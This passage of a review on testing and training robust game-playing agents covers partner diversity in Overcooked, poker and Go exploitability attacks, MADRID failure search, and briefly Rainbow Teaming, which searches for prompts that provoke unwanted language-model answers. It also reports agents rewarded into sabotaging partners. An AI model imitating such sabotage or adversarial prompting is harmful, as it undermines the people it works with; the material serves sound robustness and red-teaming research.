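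which is their score after swapping partners divided by their score with their own partners. The two onion fetchers would have a similarity close to 1. Two cooks who act alike except that one walks clockwise round a ring-shaped kitchen and the other anticlockwise might differ in only a few actions, but they would keep colliding with each other's partners, so their similarity would be low.

Low cross-play scores can also come from sabotage rather than different conventions. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), Lauffer, Shah and colleagues trained CoMeDi agents in a small kitchen called "cramped room". The agents scored 220 with their own partners and 2 when partners were swapped. CoMeDi had rewarded them for scoring badly with others, so they stood in front of the plates to stop an unfamiliar partner from finishing a dish. With a method that prevents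 sabotage, agents scored 240 both before and after the swap, so the kitchen apparently has very little room for incompatible conventions.

*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), one of the two studies that disagree, takes a fourth approach and compares written descriptions of the partners. It uses a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers, then averages the distances between the lists. The distance is zero for identical descriptions and about 1.41 for completely unrelated ones. This measure reflects differences that a person would recognise, such as "only carries onions", but the partners don't always behave as described.

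### Why two studies disagree

Teiletche and colleagues used a language model to generate many descriptions of possible partners, pick the best ones, and write a short program for each. Another model suggested corrections based on how the program played. An automated judge rated the finished partners as following their descriptions in 66% of test games on average, compared with 43% for partners trained by reinforcement learning with reward functions written from the same descriptions.

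They then trained cooperators with pools of eight partners. In some pools all eight were different, while others contained copies of only one, two, three, four or six distinct partners. The total amount of training was the same for every pool, and they repeated the experiment five times with new partners.

Every cooperator trained with one or two distinct partners scored about zero with at least one of the unfamiliar test partners. With three or more, the average score with the worst test partner rose to as much as 39. Adding the fourth distinct partner raised the average score over all the test partners by 34%, and then the gains levelled off. The diversity of the descriptions also stopped growing at about four partners, presumably because the kitchen has only a few distinct jobs.

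The cooperators' behaviour helps explain the improvement. With the test partners, a cooperator trained on Teiletche and colleagues' pool divided its work fairly evenly among loading onions, starting the pot, scooping soup and serving. Cooperators trained on self-play or FCP pools never loaded an onion. Most partners in those pools fetched the onions themselves, so the cooperators had never needed to.

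The new pool gave the highest average score in *Overcooked* and three simpler games, though CoMeDi was within the margin of error in two of the games. With the worst partner in *Overcooked*, the new pool averaged 31.2, compared with CoMeDi's 11.2. The standard deviation over the five runs was 44.6, so one or two good runs may account for much of that lead.

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues found the opposite in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They used a "quality diversity" search, which divides possible behaviours into boxes and looks for the best team to fill each one. They defined the boxes by how often agents picked up onions, picked up dishes and put ingredients in a pot. They then compared the resulting pool with four existing ones in six kitchens, including one from TrajeDi, which trains partners to have different trajectories.

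| Partner pool | Variation in skill | Spread of tasks performed | Partner-swap score | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| MEP | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| FCP | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Quality diversity | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The quality-diversity pool had the widest spread of tasks, but its cooperator scored lowest with new partners. Hedayatian and colleagues suggest that this cooperator never learned to work out what its partner was doing. Their evidence is the partner-swap score, which is a cooperator's score over a full episode with one training partner minus its score when a second training partner takes over halfway through. If the cooperator ignores its partner's earlier behaviour, the difference should average about zero over all pairs, because each partner is swapped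 in as often as it is swapped out. A cooperator that has formed expectations about its first partner should do worse after the swap, which gives a positive score.

Ranking the five pools by swap score gives a similar order to ranking them by their scores with new partners, with a rank correlation of 0.7. With only five pools, however, a random ordering would give a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The correlation for the spread of tasks is −0.4, but it changes to +0.2 without the quality-diversity pool. The evidence that one very diverse pool did badly is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a general rule.

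The two studies also differ in ways that make their results easier to reconcile.

| | Teiletche and colleagues | Hedayatian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the partners arose | Programs written from descriptions | Changes to the last layer of one trained network |
| Measure of diversity | Distance between descriptions | Spread in counts of tasks |
| What differed between pools | Number of distinct partners, from the same source | The entire method of building the pool |
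| Test partners | Fixed programs with distinct jobs | Agents trained with random rewards for events |

Teiletche and colleagues' experiment with pool size tests diversity more cleanly than Hedayatian and colleagues' experiment, because its pools differed in little besides size. Hedayatian and colleagues' quality-diversity pool also varied much less in skill than their other four pools, so its cooperator may have had less practice with poor players.

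The choice of test partners may have influenced both results, because the winning pool in each study was probably the one most like the test partners. Teiletche and colleagues trained with programs that each had a clear job and tested with other programs of the same kind, although people specified the test programs without using a language model. Hedayatian and colleagues generated their test partners with a method very similar to HSP, and HSP did best. Neither study used people as test partners.

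The most plausible explanation is that a new partner helps if it requires a response the cooperator has not yet learned, and if the cooperator can recognise when to use that response. Going from one kitchen job to four meets both conditions. Adding partners who load three, four or five onions makes the tasks more varied but requires no new response, and it may even make learning harder. In Ni and colleagues' signalling game, their partner-identifying system, which groups partners by the similarity measure above, pulled ahead of a single cooperator only as the pool of partners grew. Its advantage also increased with pool size in *Overcooked*.

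No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Researchers would need to build pools of training partners that are equal in size and skill but differ on only one measure of diversity, train the same kind of cooperator on each pool, and test all the cooperators with partners from several sources, including people.

### More levels, more kitchens

An agent can also train in a wider range of environments. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues measured how many are enough in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, for the same total number of steps, and tested them on new levels.

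Agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. In some games, the gap closed only after about 10,000 training levels. In many games, having enough training levels also raised scores on those levels, even though the agent saw each one less often. With too many levels to memorise, the agent apparently had to learn skills that worked on all of them. But the number of levels is a poor guide to which changes an agent can handle, because all the levels can share an accidental feature, such as the coin at the right-hand end of CoinRun's levels.

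Varied environments can also prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. Jha and colleagues showed this first in their grid game, where two agents must go to different goal squares. When the researchers moved the goals and the agents' starting positions in every episode, no fixed route worked, and self-play produced agents that coordinated well with unfamiliar partners. These agents came within about 2.5% of an ideal partner's score on a layout they had not trained on. FCP agents, which had trained with varied partners on one layout, coped with new partners there but failed when the layout changed slightly.

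The researchers then built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different *Overcooked* kitchens and trained agents in them by self-play for 3 billion steps, leaving out the five standard kitchens. In those five kitchens, these agents did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained there by self-play, FCP, or E3T. E3T adds randomness to a training partner and teaches the agent to predict the partner's actions. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the FCP and E3T agents scored zero.

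The results with people were less one-sided. Eighty participants played, 40 in each of two standard kitchens. The many-kitchen agents scored higher with them than FCP agents but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in the test kitchen. Participants still preferred the many-kitchen agents, which bumped into them less and seemed to adapt more. Jha and colleagues suggest that getting out of the way may have lowered the agents' scores, particularly if a person was using a slow strategy.

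### Varying partners and environments together

Training in many environments does not always prevent agents from forming private conventions. Zhang and colleagues used a foraging game in which two agents must go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with both varied positions and varied partners.

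The results may differ from those in Jha and colleagues' game because the two games require different things. Partners who need different squares can each take whichever one the other leaves free, but partners who need the same square must agree on one, and two agents that defer to each other could keep switching. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two studies also used different training details. But self-play agents trained on many kitchens also had private habits. When Zhang and colleagues put them in the same corner of the ring-shaped kitchen with an onion, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

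Zhang and colleagues turned these differences into a partner pool. They trained six self-play agents across generated kitchens, saved copies from early, middle and late in training, and then trained a cooperator with all the copies, also in generated kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried training a standard network on both kinds of variety, without good results, so Zhang and colleagues gave their network a second task, predicting the next state of the game. Since the next state depends on the partner's move, the network can predict it well only if it learns something about the partner. Without this task, the cooperator scored clearly lower with unfamiliar partners.

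In a test with 73 people in two standard kitchens, the cooperator scored significantly higher than agents trained with FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, many kitchens alone, or a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. The comparison did not include E3T, which outscored the many-kitchen agents in Jha and colleagues' study.

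The cooperator also appeared to judge how skilled its partner was. The researchers could tell from its network's internal activity whether an AI partner came from early, middle or late in training, and more accurately as the episode went on. In one situation, the cooperator put its last onion in the nearest pot if the partner was well trained and likely to help fill it. With a less trained partner, it used the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. Hedayatian and colleagues think that training with their most diverse pool failed to produce this ability.

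### Self-play on the road

Self-play can also produce varied behaviour if the copies have different aims. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic. One network controlled all the road users, but the researchers varied each one's vehicle and rewards, so a driver might share the road with cautious and aggressive copies of itself.

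The policy had never trained on human driving, yet it beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, including scenarios recorded from real traffic. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

This supports the idea that self-play needs varied situations more than it needs separately trained partners. Driving may be an easier case than Hanabi, though, because road layouts, lanes and the shared wish to avoid a crash rule out many arbitrary conventions. The tests also do not establish how safe the policy would be on a real road, because recorded drivers do not respond to a new car and the 17.5-year figure describes simulated traffic.

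### Difficult partners who still cooperate

AlphaStar's exploiter agents made the main agents stronger by looking for ways to beat them. The same idea fails in a cooperative game, because the easiest way for a partner to lower the learner's score is to refuse to cooperate. The learner gains nothing from this, since no response can raise the score.

Lauffer and colleagues restrict an adversary to policies that are a best response to some possible partner. Suppose a learner chooses A or B and the adversary, acting as its partner, chooses C, D or E. The team earns 1 for A with C or for B with D, loses 1 whenever the adversary picks E, and earns 0 otherwise. An unrestricted adversary always picks E, but the restriction rules E out because it is never a best response. If the learner always plays A, the restricted adversary picks D, which is the best response to B. This gives the learner a reason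 to play B too, and by choosing A and B equally often it earns at least 0.5 on average with any partner the restriction allows.

In larger games, checking every possible partner is impractical. The researchers' method, Rational Policy Gradient, gives the adversary a private training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to score well with its manipulator, so it has no incentive to sabotage a game. The manipulator calculates how its play will change what the adversary learns, and uses this to steer the adversary towards habits that the learner handles badly. The adversary also plays a few games with the learner during training, so that the learner's behaviour isn't completely unfamiliar to it. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

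When Lauffer and colleagues used this method to attack a self-play agent in the cramped kitchen, the agent's score fell from 240 to 4.6. The attacker had learned to walk anticlockwise around the agent, which played as if its partner would go clockwise. In the same kitchen, and in one where each cook depends on the other for ingredients, agents trained with a version of the method worked well with almost any partner. In two harder kitchens, they didn't work perfectly with unfamiliar partners but still did better than self-play agents.

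The protection depends on what the adversary searches for. The researchers trained agents in several ways to play a coin-collecting game, where agents earn points for choosing the same colour without seeing each other. They then attacked the trained agents by searching for partners with whom the trained agent did poorly but another agent could do well.

| Training | Reward in training | Reward under attack |
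|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Rational adversaries that look for incompatible strategies | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Rational adversaries that minimise the learner's reward | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Rational adversaries that maximise the learner's avoidable loss | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Searching for incompatible strategies helped in the kitchens but gave little protection here. The last method did best under attack, but the test favoured it because the method's own adversaries searched for the same kind of weakness as the attack.

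### Compute and peak performance

Varied training nearly always takes more computing. A partner pool requires a training run for every partner before the cooperator can start training. Zhang and colleagues list 3 billion steps per agent, so six partners and a cooperator use 21 billion, seven times as many as one of Jha and colleagues' self-play agents. Each of the two stages took about a day on a cluster of A100 graphics processors. Rational Policy Gradient needs extra computing because its manipulators have to calculate how their behaviour will affect another agent's future learning.

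The comparison can reverse when an agent has to work in many kitchens. Methods that train in a single kitchen need a new pool of partners and a new cooperator for each one, while an agent trained across kitchens can start work in an unfamiliar one immediately. Teiletche and colleagues reduce training time in another way, by using short programs as partners. These programs need no training and add almost nothing to the time it takes to train a cooperator.

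Varied training can also lower an agent's best score under familiar conditions. In the coin game, the agent that held up best under attack earned 0.93 in training, compared with 0.98 for self-play. Jha and colleagues found the same trade-off when they gave their many-kitchen agents another 100 million steps, about 3% of the original training, in one kitchen. The agents got better at working with unfamiliar partners in that kitchen but worse in kitchens they had never seen.

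## How do researchers look for failures before they occur in use?

Varied training prepares an agent only for the changes its designers thought of, so testers have to look for failures the designers missed. One lost game proves that an agent can lose in that way, but a long run of wins proves much less, and its strength as evidence depends on how the tester chose the games.

If the tests are a random sample of the conditions the agent will meet, testers can use a run of passes to estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. An agent that fails with probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so a tester who sees 1,000 passes and no failures can be fairly confident that the failure rate is under 0.3%. The limit no longer holds if conditions change after the test, or if an opponent can choose them.

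### Exploitability in poker

Calculating a policy's exact exploitability is the strongest test it can pass, because the calculation covers every possible opponent. By 2011, researchers could do this for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points. Lisý and Bowling's *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) recounts that a program called Cepheus essentially solved this game in 2015. Its strategy fills 11 terabytes and took more than 900 processor-years to compute.

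The exact figures also showed that match results reveal little about a program's worst case. *DeepStack* (2017), a paper on a later poker program, reports no discernible relation in limit hold'em between how well programs do against each other and how exploitable they are.

No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any number of their chips, can have more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for an exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling therefore built a simple attacker called local best response. It can look up how likely the program under test is to take each action with each possible hand. It starts by treating every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. Whenever the program acts, the attacker multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it. If the program raises 80% of the time with two aces and 20% with two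 sevens, a raise quadruples the odds of aces relative to sevens.

The attacker then compares its options by looking one action ahead. If there is no earlier bet to match, the expected gain from betting a chips is

f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a]

where f is the chance that the program folds and w is the attacker's chance of winning if it does not. The formula assumes that nobody bets again. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the attacker considers betting 10 more. If the program folds 40% of the time and the attacker wins 45% of the remaining hands, the bet is worth 6.1 chips. Checking (betting nothing) with a 50% chance of winning is worth 5, so the attacker bets.

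Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from poker competitions and one experimental program against an attacker that could choose from 56 bet sizes. The table shows the attacker's average winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets).

| Program | Attacker may bet from the start | Attacker waits until the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
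| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| Experimental, with exact card information | 1,607 | 2,403 |

A player who folds every hand loses an average of 750 units (thousandths of a big blind) per hand, because the compulsory bets are one big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the others. All four competition programs would therefore have lost much less to their worst opponent by folding every hand. Yet Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition, where the margin in each match among the top three was less than 24 units.

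The two columns show that the result depends strongly on the attacker. When the attacker could bet from the start, it put in too much money before it had learned much about the program's cards. A tester who had run only that version would have concluded that the two Hyperborean programs were safer than folding.

The result for the experimental program was even more misleading. The program had trained with only a few bet sizes, and an attacker restricted to those sizes lost 536 units a hand, even though an exact best response using the same sizes would have won 90.

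An attacker's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability because a best response does at least as well as any legal strategy, including the attacker's. If an attacker wins 5,062, exploitability is at least 5,062. If the attacker loses 536, exploitability could still be almost anything, so the loss is little evidence that the program is hard to exploit.

### Attackers that learn

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb that suits poker and has no obvious equivalent in other games. *Approximate exploitability* replaces the rule with a deeper search and a neural network that learns to predict how well the attacker will do from each position. In games with hidden information, the attacker still calculates the exact probability of each hand the opponent might hold.

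Researchers first tried the attacker on policies with known weaknesses. Against a player who acts at random in limit hold'em, it found about 90% of the true exploitability, compared with 65% for local best response. Such trials help testers interpret a later failure to find weaknesses, because they give some idea of what the attacker would probably miss.

The learned attacker does not always do better than local best response. It won 1,259 units a hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot, while local best response had won as much as 4,020 from the original by waiting for the last two rounds. Every attack gives a valid lower bound on how much the program it was run against can lose, so a tester can run several and keep the highest result.

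In Go, the learned attacker won about 20% of games against one AlphaZero-style program and 40% against another when both programs searched 800 positions per move. The researchers then changed the attacker's training, starting it against a victim that searched one position per move and raising the number in steps to 800. Wang and colleagues read the published results as a 90% win rate against the program without search and 65% when it searched 800 positions per move. They estimate that with 800 positions per move the program played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

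After only the first attempt, a tester would have thought these programs won most of their games even against a specialist. Similarly, a patched version of KataGo won every game against the old attacker and then lost to a new one. A report of a failed attack should therefore state how much computing the attacker used, how it trained, and whether it had beaten similar programs before.

Training an attacker can also show how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc, a small form of poker, a policy that always folds and a rough approximation of an equilibrium have almost the same exploitability (1 and 1.01), but the attacker found the second harder to exploit. A developer who expects only casual opponents might reasonably care about this difference.

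### Tests with unfamiliar players

Cross-play is a better test of a cooperative agent than exploitability, which is the wrong measure when partners are not trying to beat the agent. But a single cross-play average can hide the reason for a low score. Suppose six agents belong to two camps of three, and any pair scores 20 within a camp and 2 across camps. Each agent averages 9.2 with the other five, the same as if every pair scored 9.2. The full table of pairings shows two incompatible conventions in the first case and uniformly mediocre play in the second. Even if every score in the table is high, the test covers only the kinds of partner the tester included.

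Melting Pot, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2021, tests agents alongside players that the agents' developers have not seen. It separates a game's rules and surroundings, called the substrate, from the other players, called the background population. Developers can train agents on the substrate as much as they like, but the agents meet the background population only in the final test. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the tested agent form the majority and a few background players join them. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agent is in the minority and has to fit in with the background players' habits.

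The 2024 Concordia contest applied this design to language-model agents in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests overlap but are not identical. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The agents read and write ordinary text, and a program called the Game Master decides the results of their actions. In one game, friends choose a pub when one may be unexpectedly closed. In others, fruit merchants haggle over prices, or workers decide whether to join a strike that succeeds only if enough of them take part.

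All 25 teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which prevented a richer team from winning with a better model. The teams wrote only the surrounding code, such as the agent's memory and the instructions it gave the model. They practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested their agents in 14 new ones with different settings and unfamiliar players, some of whom were deliberately uncooperative. The best agents went on to play one another.

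The average score was 0.426, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in a scenario. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". The average approached 0.9 in one scenario but was below 0.5 in most. These scores don't measure how close the agents came to the best achievable result, because the theoretical maximum may be unachievable when a partner refuses to cooperate.

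Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the new ones. Smith and colleagues suggest overfitting, though the new scenarios may also have been harder. If the agents were overfitted, the developers did this through the code they wrote, since the language model's weights never changed. Someone who keeps adjusting an agent's instructions until it does well in five familiar situations can make it worse at handling others, even without reinforcement learning.

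An agent can score low in the contest without being bad at cooperating, because the model, Gemma 2, sometimes produced text unrelated to the game, which would have spoiled even a good plan. Gemma 2 is also a small model from 2024, so the contest is much better evidence for this way of testing than for what language-model agents can do in 2026.

### Searching for situations that cause mistakes

An agent may also play badly from particular positions, whoever the opponent is. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used a method called MADRID to search for such positions in a football simulator. They tested TiZero, which had trained for 45 days and was then the strongest program for the full 11-against-11 game.

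MADRID uses a quality-diversity search, like the one Hedayatian and colleagues used to build a varied pool of cooks. A situation consists of the positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. The researchers divided the pitch into 160 areas and chose 51 reference policies for comparison, which were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs supplied with the simulator. Each combination of ball area and reference policy has its own box, giving 8,160 boxes in total. The search works as follows:

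1. Fill some of the boxes with random situations.
2. Pick a stored situation and move the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. Play the new situation four times with the reference policy against TiZero, and four times with TiZero against itself.
4. Calculate how much better the reference policy did than TiZero would have done in its place.
5. Store the new situation if its box is empty or if it shows a larger gap than the situation already there, then return to step 2.

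A goal for the side under test counts as 1, a goal against it as −1 and no goal as 0, so the largest possible gap between the reference policy and TiZero is 2. In one situation the gap was 1.75. This would happen if the reference policy scored in all four attempts, while TiZero conceded in three of its four and neither side scored in the other.

TiZero did slightly better on average than the reference policies when the researchers chose situations at random. But in about 90% of the situations MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero in about 70% of cases, even though each attempt lasted only 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match.

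TiZero makes recognisable mistakes in the recordings. It often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and it sometimes shot into its own goal for no apparent reason. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents rather than tackle them, so an attacker who ran slowly could get past three of them. It also shot from narrow angles when a teammate was in a better position.

A failure in this test is convincing because a reference policy did better from the same position. If the position were hopeless, the reference policy would concede too, and the gap between the two would not be large. But the search can place the players anywhere, so some of these positions may never occur in a real match.

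Chance can also exaggerate the gaps. If a reference policy scores in 30% of attempts from some position, it has a 0.8% probability of scoring four times out of four. A search that makes four attempts at each of 1,000 similar positions will therefore produce about eight such results on average. Because the search keeps the largest gap it finds in each box, a tester should replay every stored situation many more times before counting it as a failure.

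Passing would be much weaker evidence, because MADRID can detect a mistake only if one of the reference policies avoids it. Of the 51 reference policies, 48 were earlier versions of TiZero, so a bad habit that TiZero acquired early in training could appear in nearly all of them. Including programs trained by other methods would reduce this risk.

Researchers can use the same search method to look for weaknesses in language models. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes Rainbow Teaming, which alters written prompts instead of players' positions and stores the prompts most likely to provoke an unwanted answer. Meta used it to test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

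### Small tests with a clear answer

Testers can check directly for failures that are easy to anticipate. Programmers write unit tests, short checks that one part of a program does what it should. In 2021, Knott and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that play *Overcooked*. Each test puts the agent in a particular situation, often with an awkward partner, and checks whether it responds sensibly. For example, if the partner is standing still with a plate in a narrow passage, a capable agent should find another route or another job instead of pushing against the partner for the rest of the game.

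Knott and colleagues used their tests to compare several ways of making agents more robust, and found differences that the average score generally did not show. A failed unit test also shows the developer what to repair. But a pass covers only the situation tested, and designers can write tests only for problems that someone has imagined.

Writing a unit test requires knowing the right response, which is difficult if the program plays better than any person. A consistency check avoids this problem by comparing two of the program's answers. In chess, a tester can flip a position top to bottom, swap the colours and change whose turn it is. The two positions are equivalent, so the player to move should have the same chance of winning in both. If the program estimates 80% for one and 30% for the other, at least one estimate is wrong by 25 percentage points or more, whatever the correct figure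 is.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency tests for superhuman programs in 2023, and found that a strong chess engine sometimes gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. These tests need neither an expert nor a trained attacker, so a tester can run them on millions of positions.

However, consistency is a much lower standard than accuracy. A program that rated every position at 50% would never contradict itself. KataGo by default averages its suggested moves over the symmetries of the Go board, so it should do well in a test that reflects or rotates the board, yet it still loses ring-shaped groups of stones to adversarial opponents. Averaging removes contradictions between versions of a position, but it doesn't correct a mistake that appears in all of them.

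### Planned surprises and warning signals

An agent that can adapt may need a different kind of test, in which conditions change partway through. SAIL-ON, a programme that the US military research agency DARPA announced in 2019, was designed to measure how well agents handle novelty. An agent first plays a familiar game. The evaluators then change something, such as a rule or how an object behaves, at a point unknown to the agent's developers. They record how long the agent takes to notice, how often it reports a change when there was none, and how well it plays afterwards.

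Measuring detection separately from recovery is useful because an agent can be good at one and bad at the other. One agent might notice that the rules of *Monopoly* have changed but not know how to respond, while another might recover by trial and error without recognising the change. Researchers could also use the simplified Atari games as planned surprises, though the agents in those tests had fixed weights and were not scored on whether they noticed the change.

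The evaluators have to keep the changes secret, or developers will prepare for them. The changes also have to make the old strategy less effective, or an agent could pass without adapting to the new rule. To check this, the evaluators can run an agent that never adapts through the same test. If it does equally well, the change was too mild to measure adaptation.

A deployed agent could also monitor itself for warning signs. One possible sign is a sudden swing in its estimate of who is winning, because a well-calibrated estimate should rarely change sharply. In the ring attack on KataGo, this warning would usually have come too late to save the game, but it would still have flagged the game for a developer to examine. Another possible sign is unusual activity inside the network, though monitoring for this would probably also have flagged the random opponent in Gleave and colleagues' robot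 games, which was mostly harmless.

False alarms become a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 games involve an attack, and that a monitor flags nine of them along with 1% of the ordinary games. It will raise about 109 alarms, of which roughly 100 are false. That may be acceptable if a person only reviews the recordings afterwards, but such an alarm would be a poor reason to stop the agent in the middle of a game unless stopping does very little harm.

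### Can measurements in training forecast failure?

Testing would take less work if a number that developers already record during training could predict which agents will fail. Evidence from games suggests that playing strength is not a reliable predictor. Of the two AlphaZero-style Go programs in *Approximate exploitability*, the weaker one won only 23% of its games against the other, a difference of 207 Elo points, but it lost to the attacker about half as often as the stronger one did. In poker, Act1 lost to Slumbot in the 2016 competition but lost less to Lisý and Bowling's strongest attack. Two pairs of programs are too few to establish that stronger players are more exploitable, but they show that a developer who always keeps the winner may be keeping the more fragile program.

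More recent research offers a few signals for particular settings, such as the entropy collapse in Sokota and colleagues' Stratego program and Hedayatian and colleagues' partner-swap score. A developer could watch for either, but a policy with steady entropy may still be unsafe, and the evidence for the swap score comes from only five pools.

The Concordia contest comes closer to forecasting. Before it began, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it would require, such as persuasion, negotiation or following a convention. Smith and colleagues later found that agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower, on average, in scenarios with one of several such labels. Statistical models that used the labels, the game and the agent's role predicted scores significantly better than guessing the same score every time.

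This is useful for deciding where to test, because a scenario that requires persuasion is likely to be difficult. But guessing the same value every time is an easy standard to beat, and the models were trained on scores from the contest itself. They can describe which agents struggled with which demands, but they do not show that a developer could have predicted an agent's failures from its training record alone. The teams that did best in practice and worse in the final test had in effect made such a prediction incorrectly.

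A convincing forecast would need a stricter experiment. Researchers could train perhaps 50 agents with different methods, measure each in several ways, and publish their predictions before anyone attacks the agents or pairs them with new partners. They would then have to test the best measurement in a game that wasn't used to choose it. With only a handful of agents, some measurement will nearly always match the results by chance.

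### Combining the tests for one agent

Suppose a studio wants to add an AI player to an online football game with human teammates and opponents. No single test covers both, and the studio also plans to change the rules from time to time. A tester could combine the methods, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

| Test | How the tester applies it | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|
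| Consistency check | Reflect the pitch left to right and compare the agent's choices | A preference for one side that the game does not justify |
| Unit tests | Set up an offside teammate, an open goal or a slow opponent | A basic mistake that the designers anticipated |
| Search for situations | Run MADRID with reference policies from several training methods | Positions in which a known policy would have played better |
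| Cross-play | Add teammates from other training runs, imitators of human players and then people | Reliance on private habits |
| Trained attacker | Freeze the agent and train several opponents against it | A weakness that an opponent could use repeatedly |
| Planned surprise | Change the speed of the ball partway through a series of matches | Failure to notice a change or adjust to it |

Testing in this order saves work, because an agent that shoots into its own goal needs repair before anyone spends weeks training an attacker against it. After each repair, the tester has to rerun the earlier tests, since retraining can make an agent lose skills it had, as happened with Gleave and colleagues' runner. The tester also needs to train new attackers, because the old ones were trained against the agent as it was before the repair.

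It is better to test a repaired agent on whole types of situation that were left out of its retraining. Suppose the search finds 200 situations in which the agent passes to offside players. If the studio trains on half of them and tests on the rest, the agent can pass the test by learning to handle near-copies of one problem without learning the offside rule. Holding back every free kick, for example, lets the studio check whether the repair works there too.

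This plan would still miss some failures because the tests mostly change one condition at a time, while real use may change several. The agent might cope with either a faster ball or an unfamiliar teammate alone, but fail when it meets both. With ten variations of each of the six conditions that can shift, there are 60 single changes to test, but 1,500 combinations of two and 20,000 combinations of three.

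Other problems take longer to appear than the tests allow. A search that stops after 128 steps cannot find a habit that loses matches in the second half. A week of trials with human players will not show what happens after months, when thousands of opponents have told each other what works. An attacker with a larger budget than the studio's could also find a weakness that all the studio's attackers missed.

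The tests also depend on what the studio counts as success. If it wants teammates to enjoy playing with the agent but measures only goals and wins, an agent that never gives the ball to weaker players could get through every test in the table.
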